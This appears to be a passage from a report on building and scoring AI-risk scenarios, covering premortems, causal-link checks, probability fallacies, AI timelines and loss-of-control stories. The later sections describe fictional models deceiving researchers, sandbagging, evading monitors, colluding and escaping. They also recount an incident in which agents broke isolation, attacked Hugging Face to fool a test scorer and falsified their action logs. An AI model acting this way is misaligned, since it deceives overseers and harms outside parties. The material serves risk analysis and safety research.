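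The exercise seems to work partly because the team treats the failure as certain, though Klein's wording makes it easy to credit the act of imagining a later date instead. Collins describes the comparison as between an event that has certainly happened and one that may happen, and he reports no separate benefit from imagining a later date. In a 2010 trial of the premortem, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins also thought certainty was part of what made it work, along with the focus on reasons for failure. A planner should therefore tell her team "the hospitals failed", and not "imagine it is 2030 and consider whether the hospitals might fail".

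Later studies have mostly measured confidence. In the 2010 trial, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and imagining its failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks or its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested 53 students with a university's plan for handling a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people working alone and in groups. But lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with, and imagining failure would presumably lower confidence in a good plan too.

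A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, gives better support. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave the teams 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics judged the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the unlikely but serious problems that the people in the real case had missed.

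Finding a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that had a year to make a video game. Each team listed about 18 reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified theirs. Shell's planners had much the same trouble getting managers to act on their warnings about oil.

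These were all modest-sized projects, and nobody has shown that the premortem works for a society over ten years. It takes so little effort that it is still worth using. For scenario writing, its weakness is that it produces separate reasons, and someone still has to put them in order and check that each could lead to the next.

### Testing each link

A writer who works backward from the ending can easily make people do whatever that ending requires. To guard against this, she can go through the finished chain from the beginning and ask, for each link, who acts, why it is in their interest, what capability they need, when they need it by, and what an outside observer would see.

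Asking about timing helps writers catch errors that are easy to miss in a summary. The AI Futures Project wanted to have the United States and China agree to pause AI development in a later scenario. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the team then noticed each side would need a way to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

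Sudden leaps in capability deserve suspicion too, because they usually mean that the writer has merged several steps into one and left out points where somebody might have intervened. Kokotajlo marked down the entry in which superintelligence arrives out of nowhere, and Barak has a similar complaint about a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barak doubts that events will follow *AI 2027* either, but he finds it much more realistic because it has a series of gradually more capable systems inside companies and governments that behave believably.

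For the question about interests, the AI Futures Project suggests asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" It is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits on what it can do. This is close to a Nash equilibrium in game theory. If an actor in the story could help itself by doing something else, the writer must either let it do so or explain why it doesn't. For example, two countries that were racing to build powerful AI will probably look for ways to cheat on a treaty that stops them, so if neither tries, the writer must explain why.

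One reader objected that Donald Trump's tariffs and changing export controls don't follow from any nation's interests, and that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy without changing either country's incentives. This is a fair point against anyone who treats countries as perfectly rational. The AI Futures Project had already allowed that actors can be ignorant, fail to coordinate or overlook an option, but it wants the writer to say which of these is happening. A scenario can include a president who acts out of pride, as long as it shows his pride before the plot depends on it.

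### A worked example in five links

Suppose a health ministry wants to prepare for a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals. It starts with patients dying because hospitals cannot use their computers, and works backward through the causes until it reaches something close to the present. The table lists the resulting events in chronological order. The dates and the figure of 50 hospitals are invented, but the ministry needs details like these to test the story.

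| Link | Who acts, and why | What they need | By when | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An open-weight model nears the frontier in cyber skill | A developer behind the leaders publishes its model to win users | Enough computing power and talent to stay about a year behind | June 2028 | The model's scores on independent tests |
| 2. Criminals adopt it | Extortion gangs, because it makes attacks cheaper | Hardware to run the model | October 2028 | Reports of its use in smaller attacks |
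| 3. Hospitals remain unpatched | Managers put money into wards before software | Nothing new, since they already lack the staff | Still true in January 2029 | Audits that find out-of-date systems |
| 4. Attacks hit 50 hospitals in one week | Gangs, in a hurry to get paid before hospitals close a shared weakness | The ability to attack many targets at once | January 2029 | Hospitals disconnecting systems and turning ambulances away |
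| 5. Recovery takes long enough to cost lives | Hospitals and repair firms do their best, but there are too few experts | Working backups and staff who can manage on paper, which many hospitals lack | February 2029 | Cancelled operations, and later a rise in deaths |

In the first link, "near the frontier" needs a definition, because the frontier moves. It could mean near the best closed model of June 2028 or near the best one of June 2027, which is much easier to match. The ministry chooses the 2027 model, because hospitals with old software are vulnerable to a year-old model too.

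In the second link, the criminals have a good reason to want an open-weight model. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering an American company's model for an attack. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, he may as well try, but if the company monitors its users, he risks exposing the whole plan. If he runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, he doesn't have to worry about the company.

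Hospital managers who leave old systems running may be following their incentives, which would make the third link consistent with equilibrium even though no hospital wants to be attacked. Barak notes that many hospitals can't afford full-time security staff, and that the cost of insecure software often falls on someone other than its developer.

That explanation works only for a limited time. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, partly because even a small organisation could have AI agents installing its updates and watching its network around the clock, but he thinks attackers may adopt the technology sooner. The chain works only if that gap lasts until January 2029, so the ministry must explain why hospitals have not bought the agents by then. Perhaps they have to wait for the next budget, or won't let an AI agent change systems that patients depend on. If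 neither explanation is convincing, the ministry must set the story earlier or drop it.

The equilibrium question causes the most trouble for the fourth link. Extortion gangs want to be paid, and attacking 50 hospitals in a week would bring police forces and intelligence agencies after them, so they would usually do better to attack a few at a time. The ministry answers that the hospitals share a weakness that won't last, so a gang that waits gets nothing, and several gangs may realize this at once. The attacker could instead be a hostile state that wants disruption rather than money, but then the second link and the signs an observer should look for would also have to change.

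The last link depends heavily on the number of hospitals in the fourth. When one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can go to the next one and outside experts can arrive within hours. If 50 lose theirs at once, the neighbouring hospitals may be in the same state, and the same few repair firms have 50 urgent calls to answer.

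## How much probability a detailed scenario can carry

The hospital story is much less likely than any one of its steps, because all of them have to happen. The whole story feels believable because each step is believable.

### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose the ministry's experts see a 0.9 probability that the open-weight model appears on time. Given such a model, they put the chance that criminals adopt it at 0.8. Given both, they say 0.7 for hospitals that still have unpatched systems in January 2029, then 0.6 for the mass attack and 0.5 for a recovery slow enough to cost lives. These are invented numbers, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones. The probability of the chain is the product of all five:

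0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

Each link in the story is at least 50% likely, but the whole story has only about a 15% chance of happening. Adding links lowers that chance further. A story with ten links at 0.8 each has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

With a vertical bar for "given that", the rule for a chain of n events is:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

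Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, which assumes the earlier links have already happened. In the second link, gangs use the model in smaller attacks, which would warn hospital managers. So the 0.7 has to be the chance that hospitals are still unpatched after the warning. An expert who thought only about the usual state of hospital software might say 0.9, and the product would be too high.

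Specific dates and quantities also make a scenario less likely. The experts' 15% is too high if the attack must come in January 2029 and hit exactly 50 hospitals. The ministry doesn't care about either detail for its own sake, and an attack on "at least 30 hospitals in one week before the end of 2030" is more likely and calls for much the same preparation.

### Unlikely stories and a likely outcome

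Suppose the ministry accounts for the exact dates and numbers in its story and lowers the story's probability to 4%. It then writes four more stories that end with patients dying because hospital computers have failed, and gives each of them 4% too. In these, criminals steal a closed model, a hostile state attacks, an attack on a cloud company also disables the hospitals' computers, or an AI agent that maintains hospital software breaks it by mistake. If no two of the five stories can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 20%.

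The ministry can therefore tell its minister that it doesn't expect any of its five stories to come true, but that the disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening. A critic who shows that one of the stories is far-fetched lowers that estimate by at most four percentage points.

Adding the probabilities only works if no two of the stories can both happen. If the five stories were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%, slightly less than the 20% from adding. The gap grows with the probabilities. Five independent routes at 30% each would add up to an impossible 150%, but the chance of at least one is about 83%.

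For the same reason, if someone put a probability on each of the five British scenarios, the total would mean little. The Government Office for Science says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will include elements of each or move from one to another.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the detailed version is one of the ways the plain version could happen. For any two events A and B, P(A and B) can't be larger than P(A). But people often judge the detailed version more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

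Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the best-known demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, presumably because the description sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller.

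Some participants might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". To check, the researchers had another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training helped. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

The experiments on causal links are more worrying for scenario writers, because a good scenario consists almost entirely of such links. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question instead described two men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55, the figure dropped to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to account for much of the error.

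Professionals make the error too. In July 1982 the same researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts whose jobs involved forecasting and planning. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together, more than three times as high.

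The second group's answer can be reasonably defended. Perhaps nobody in the first group thought of Poland, and anyone who had would have raised their estimate of a suspension. The second group would then be right to give a higher number, and the first group would have gone wrong by failing to imagine that possibility. A scenario can legitimately raise a planner's estimate by showing her a route to disaster that she had missed. But she should raise her estimate for disaster by any route, which must still be at least as high as her estimate for the specific scenario.

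Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes another objection, from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that many of these errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Whatever this means for the theory, the ministry can apply it by asking its experts to imagine 100 futures that begin today, say in how many of them hospitals suffer a mass attack, and then say in how many of *those* the attackers use an open-weight model. Experts asked this way are unlikely to give a second number larger than the first.

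Writers are at more risk than readers of overestimating a scenario's probability, because they spend longer with the story. The AI Futures Project warns that an author who has worked out a scenario in painstaking detail may overestimate its chances just because it has become easier to imagine than the scenarios nobody wrote. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

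### What happened when Tetlock tried scenarios on experts

One proposed remedy for the problem is to write several scenarios instead of one. Scenario consultants have long sold their services on roughly this basis, promising, according to Econlib (2006), to make business people less overconfident by having them imagine why they might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting and scoring experts' political forecasts, tested the idea and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

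Tetlock asked people for the probabilities of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then worked through stories of how each future might come about, and gave their probabilities again. The stories made all the futures seem more likely, even mutually exclusive ones, so the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more affected than the "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory. Foxes gave some credit to every story, including those a hedgehog could dismiss for contradicting the theory.

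A scenario exercise meant to reduce overconfidence in one future can leave people too confident in all of them. The simplest check is to add up the probabilities. If an official gives 60%, 50% and 40% to three futures that exclude each other and cover every possibility, the total is 150% when it should be 100%. Dividing each number by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%, but this assumes that the stories inflated all three in proportion, which may not be true. It is better to show her the total and let her decide which numbers to cut.

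The list also needs an entry for "none of these". Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. People don't write a scenario for each small thing that could go wrong, so they give failure too little weight. This bias would make a government too confident in its defences, even while vivid disaster stories make it too worried about particular threats.

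### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who know the product rule can make the opposite mistake. They break an outcome into a long list of steps, give each a moderate probability, multiply them, and conclude that the outcome is almost impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. Silver divided the race for the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning was flawed because a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that many voters want him, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

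Links in an AI scenario often have a common cause too. Take the ten-link story again, and suppose that everything depends on whether governments neglect AI security, which is as likely as not. If they neglect it, each link has a 0.95 chance of happening, and if they don't, each has 0.65. Each link taken alone still has a probability of 0.8, but the chance of all ten is now

½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

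which is almost three times the 0.11 that comes from treating the links as independent. Once the first five links have happened, the chance that governments are neglecting the problem has risen from 50% to 87%, and the sixth link is about 91% likely. Someone who multiplied ten separate estimates of 0.8 would have missed this.

Ignoring other routes to the same outcome causes a similar error. The hospital story requires a developer to publish a capable model, but gangs could also steal one or get around the safeguards on a closed one. If the ministry replaces the first two links with "criminals get hold of a capable model somehow" and gives that a probability of 0.9, the product rises from 15% to 19%. A critic who argues against the open-weight link therefore lowers the probability of the attack much less than he thinks.

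Scenario writers are more prone to the conjunction fallacy. A story in which events follow a particular path, with named actors and dates, is probably less likely than it feels, especially to someone who spent months writing it. Critics of scenarios are more prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. When they argue that some broad outcome won't happen because so many things would have to go wrong, they may overlook other routes to it or treat connected steps as independent.

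In the second case, a useful test is to multiply the probabilities of the steps to the opposite outcome too. For hospitals to get through to 2031 safely, they have to buy defensive tools, install them properly, keep them running and train staff to work on paper, and the repair firms have to grow. Five such steps at 0.7 each give 17%. If the ministry has also calculated a 15% chance of disaster, the two outcomes add up to 32% instead of 100%, so at least one of the lists must contain steps that aren't necessary or that tend to happen together.

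### Should a scenario have a probability at all?

The Government Office for Science doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This continues the tradition of Kahn and Wack.

Climate scientists have had the same argument. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how much to spend on avoiding it, and that if the experts don't estimate this, people who know less will. Some of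 those people would treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which nobody had claimed.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can often base a probability on repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on what people choose to do, and there are no repeated cases to measure. They feared that numbers from experts would look scientific and hide how little anybody knew.

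Schneider's point applies to the British scenarios. Without guidance, officials who can prepare for only two of the five may give each scenario 20%, or assume that the middle one is the safest choice. But Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the probability of a future depends on how people respond to it. If a government reads a frightening scenario and prevents it, a high probability may have been correct when the author assigned it but wrong a year later.

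Conditional questions deal with much of this. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single predicted date. They also recommend that forecasters say how their answers would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. The ministry might ask how likely the hospital disaster is if it pays for automatic patching, and how likely if it doesn't. If patching would cut the probability of the third link from 0.7 to 0.2, the probability of the whole chain would fall from about 15% to about 4%. That difference is more useful to the ministry than either number, and forecasters can estimate it without predicting what the ministry will do.

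The British scenarios already assume that the British government takes no new action. The Office could therefore ask forecasters how likely each scenario is on that assumption, and could still use the scenarios to test policy. It would first have to define them so that each possible future belonged to only one.

Putting probabilities in the story itself is also impractical. The AI Futures Project points out that it is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. But because a story follows only one path, readers can't tell which parts the author is sure of. *AI 2027* puts much of this information in footnotes and supplements, which is probably the best compromise if people read them.

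### The most likely year and the middle year

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the authors' mode for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027, meaning they thought it the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought superintelligence was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Many readers took the title as the date the authors expected, so the project added a note in November 2025 to correct this.

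The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give the following probabilities for the year a milestone arrives.

| Year | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 13% | 54% |
| 2030 | 10% | 64% |
| Later or never | 36% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher probability. Her median is 2029, the first year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027, even though that is her most likely year.

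*AI 2027* places the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI starts to improve itself very rapidly, in 2027, but its authors disagreed about the date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group kept the story in 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that roughly one future in five would move at least that fast.

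A one-in-five chance of something so serious is a good reason for a planner to use the scenario, and few ministries would ignore it. It is not enough reason, though, to cancel every project whose benefits would come after 2027.

### What pace should a planner assume?

Current forecasts of advanced AI still differ by about two decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The table below includes Metaculus dates from the platform's list of questions in late July 2026 and, for comparison, Kokotajlo's median from the launch of *AI 2027*.

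| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | An intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
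| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The disagreement is more complicated than the last column suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting platform needs checkable criteria, and that this tends to produce an easier target and an earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's target is very demanding, because one lagging occupation would be enough to delay meeting it.

The institute's medians also assume that the event happens this century. Its experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. By the product rule, the chance of its arrival by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two different questions, but it shows that the experts don't think general AI is more likely than not by 2050.

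The evidence doesn't strongly support either end of the range. Sarma and colleagues report that the community forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A forecast that has moved that far could move again. They add that a good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to doubt the late dates, although AI can do well on tests for years before it masters every office job.

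When one group's forecast is 2032 and another's is 2050, a planner should test her plan against both a fast future and a slow one. If she prepares only for the midpoint, 2041, she will be nine years late if the first group is right and will have spent money nine years too early if the second is. She should also ask forecasters for the probability that a capability arrives before her own deadline. If replacing hospital software takes three years, the chance of a dangerous model by 2029 matters more to her than anyone's median date for general AI.

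The deadline also depends on what she is protecting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it changes the economy. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the whole sector became much more productive. AI could spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet, but a labour ministry may still have some time to watch what happens to jobs. The health ministry has less time, because a gang needs only one capable model, whether or not the rest of the economy has adopted AI.

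The hospital story doesn't require general AI, so the pace of ordinary progress matters more. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a slower doubling time of about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. If the length doubled every seven months from twelve hours in February 2026, it would reach 192 hours by June 2028, when the hospital story begins. That is about five weeks of full-time work for a skilled person. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 1,536 hours, or about 38 weeks.

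Both projections extend a trend well past the tasks anyone has measured, and success at software tasks doesn't translate directly into success at attacking hospitals. But the ministry doesn't need to settle which projection is right before it starts. If a model that can do five weeks of work alone is enough to endanger hospitals, the first link holds at either pace, and the ministry's uncertainty is mostly about how long before June 2028 such a model will arrive.

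## Loss of control over AI systems

People lose control over AI when they can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. Three published stories describe this in enough detail to analyze: the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the story of the AI Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "Take-Off", the fifth of the British government's scenarios. In each, an AI system acquires goals that nobody intended. The stories differ in how this happens and how many chances people get to stop it.

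### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which prioritizes making its models good at AI research. It uses each model to help build the next. The speed-up in the table is how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with a model's help than with human researchers alone.

| Model | Date | Speed-up | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
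| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned, though it sticks to the company line |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | Misaligned, but not working against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Secretly working against the company |

The trouble starts in training, where OpenBrain rewards its models mainly for completing difficult tasks and can check their honesty only on questions with clear answers. On other questions, it can't tell an honest answer from one that just looks honest, so it rewards both. Agent-3 learns to produce whatever looks good to the company. It also reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, so researchers can't simply read how it reached an answer.

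OpenBrain then uses Agent-3 to help supervise the training of Agent-4, which is more capable and can predict which outputs Agent-3 will approve. Agent-4 develops strong drives to do research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it gives no weight to what people want.

The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, but no proof. Agent-4 does some alignment research better when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, though the probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. But OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

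In the AI Futures Project's race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes to Agent-4 that remove the warning signs but leave its goals unchanged. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. OpenBrain has older models monitoring Agent-5, but two of them are obsolete and another, Agent-4, is on Agent-5's side. China offers large concessions in return for a joint pause, but the American president turns down the offer because his side is winning.

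By 2028, senior officials and the armed forces rely on Agent-5. It makes a deal with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, and in 2029 both governments agree to replace the two systems with a single successor. The successor is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it finds people in the way of its factories and kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons.

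In the story, people probably lose their last plausible chance of keeping control of AI in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack. The economy is booming that month and politics has become friendlier, so a government that waited for visible harm would act far too late.

The AI Futures Project says such a plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because most of the officials already want to believe that the system is safe. The story depends much more on Agent-4's goals and the committee's decision to let Agent-4 keep working than on Agent-5's persuasiveness.

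### Sable and Take-Off

In Barak's summary of the book, an AI called Sable develops a desire to escape and take over, and manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire. It gets copies of itself out of the company, then creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. In the end, its robots or nanotechnology make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

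In *AI 2027*, one model acquires the goals and builds another that can act on them, which gives people some months to notice. Sable acquires the goals and can act on them itself. Barak objects to this sudden jump in capability. If such a jump did happen, though, a laboratory would have to rely on the defences it had in place before training started.

In Take-Off, a slower scenario from the Government Office for Science, leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029, after automated research sets off rapid self-improvement. The leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership, and China is close behind. The best system has developed goals in training that include resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to escape oversight, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Pressure to win the race makes the concerns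 easy to dismiss, and the AI gains significant control over critical systems.

The scenario stops there, in 2030, before any catastrophe. In its outlook to 2040, the Office says only that devastating harm could follow and, at the extreme, threaten human existence. Stopping early makes Take-Off a useful test for a government, because officials have to decide what to do while the economy is growing quickly and the case against the system is still unproven.

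It also closely resembles *AI 2027*. Both stories have a leaked memo and AI companies that pay people to record themselves working, and in both someone worries that a small lead in AI could leave a rival "blind and defenceless". A planner shouldn't treat them as evidence that two groups independently reached the same conclusion.

### What the stories have to assume

All three outcomes depend on the same four variables, although they don't need the same values.

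| Variable | *AI 2027* | Sable | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far AI research is automated | Almost entirely, by mid-2027 | Plays no clear part before the escape, but Sable improves itself afterwards | Far enough to set off rapid self-improvement |
| Whether misaligned goals persist | Agent-4 builds them into Agent-5 | Sable protects them by manipulating its training | They survive fixes that only seem to work |
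| The leader's margin | Two months over a Chinese rival | Large enough that no other AI stops it | Narrow, with China close behind |
| Whether anyone can detect the problem | Researchers find signs but no proof | Nobody finds it in time to stop the escape | Some people raise concerns, but leaders dismiss them |

A leader's margin over its competitors limits how long it can pause to investigate. If OpenBrain paused alone and DeepCent kept its current pace, DeepCent would catch up in about two months. In a variant of the story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only one month behind, which would halve that time. A very large margin is also dangerous, because if the leading system goes wrong, no one else has a system strong enough to help contain it.

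Automating AI research leaves less time to detect problems in a model. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are six months apart, and by September 2027 OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A two-month safety test would be thorough by today's standards, but the company would have replaced the model before the test finished.

In *AI 2027* and Take-Off, people find evidence of misalignment and then argue about it. The AI Futures Project says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in readable and honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. In *AI 2027*, two members of OpenBrain's committee would have had to change their votes to stop Agent-4, and a readable record of its plans might have persuaded them.

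### Barak's case that misalignment is bounded

The most disputed step in *AI 2027* is the one from Agent-3, which merely cuts corners, to Agent-4, which has a hidden long-term goal. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak says he can't rule out a path like *AI 2027*'s but thinks it has become less likely. He works at both OpenAI and Harvard, and says his opinions represent neither. His job at OpenAI gives him a closer view of frontier models than most of his critics have, but the company would benefit if he were right.

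He describes present misalignment as "bounded", meaning that a model that fails at a task usually fails in a way related to that task. It might follow its instructions literally and miss their purpose, or push so hard to finish that it breaks a rule the user would obviously have wanted it to keep. It generally doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

His main evidence is that scheming hasn't appeared even though models can now make long plans. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a *summary* of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. If the ability to plan were enough to produce hidden goals, one would expect to see some sign of them by now.

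If Barak is right, AI can monitor AI, because a model instructed to write software and another instructed to check it have no common goal and so no reason to collude. Either may make mistakes, but a laboratory can add more checks. If each monitor misses a dangerous action 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Adding monitors does not help if they all collude with the system they watch.

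Real monitors would probably fall somewhere in between. Three copies of the same model are likely to share some blind spots, even if none of them is hiding anything, so the laboratory should not count on 0.8%. Barak adds that bounded misalignment allows the monitor to be at least as strong as the model it watches. This would avoid OpenBrain's problem of having Agent-3 supervise something it can't understand.

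Barak gives no precise definition of bounded misalignment and doesn't claim to have shown that it is the main kind in current models. He says it may not last as models become more capable. He acknowledges that some people think models are already scheming and are good at hiding it. He also acknowledges that testing for scheming will get harder as models learn to recognise their situation, but he believes that careful monitoring, during training and afterwards, would reveal a change.

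Barak also accepts that bounded misalignment could cause extreme harm, especially where AI helps to build AI. He treats the process as continuous, with misalignment either growing or shrinking as the system improves, because it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. For example, if each generation were 10% more misaligned than the last, misalignment after 20 generations would be 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times its original level, while if each were 10% less misaligned, it would be 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 times that level. Barak is optimistic that companies can make misalignment shrink, but says this remains to be seen. He also notes that describing misalignment with a single number is a simplification, since a model could well become more obedient and less honest at the same time.

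*AI 2027* doesn't really contradict his description of present models. Agent-3 is misaligned in much the way he describes, and it makes some attempt to align Agent-4 with the company's rules. It fails because it judges Agent-4 by appearances and is unwilling to give up performance for safety. The story therefore requires only a monitor that is easy to impress, not one that schemes, and a model with bounded misalignment could be such a monitor.

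### The attack on Hugging Face

When Barak's essay appeared on 13 July 2026, OpenAI's own agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) did not disclose its role until 21 July. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they were running with reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI used only internally.

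Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

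Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were partly looking for answers that would help them pass the test, the motive given in early reports such as Fortune's in late July (Fortune, 2026), but seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check their method too, and they broke into another company's systems largely to learn how to fool that check. The scorer didn't check their method, so they could have had perfect marks by handing the answers in.

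Much of this fits bounded misalignment. The attack grew out of the assigned tasks, and the investigators reported no long-term goal unrelated to passing the test. Some agents falsified parts of the records of their actions, but when they explained why, their aim was to fool the scorer, not people. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and declined to join.

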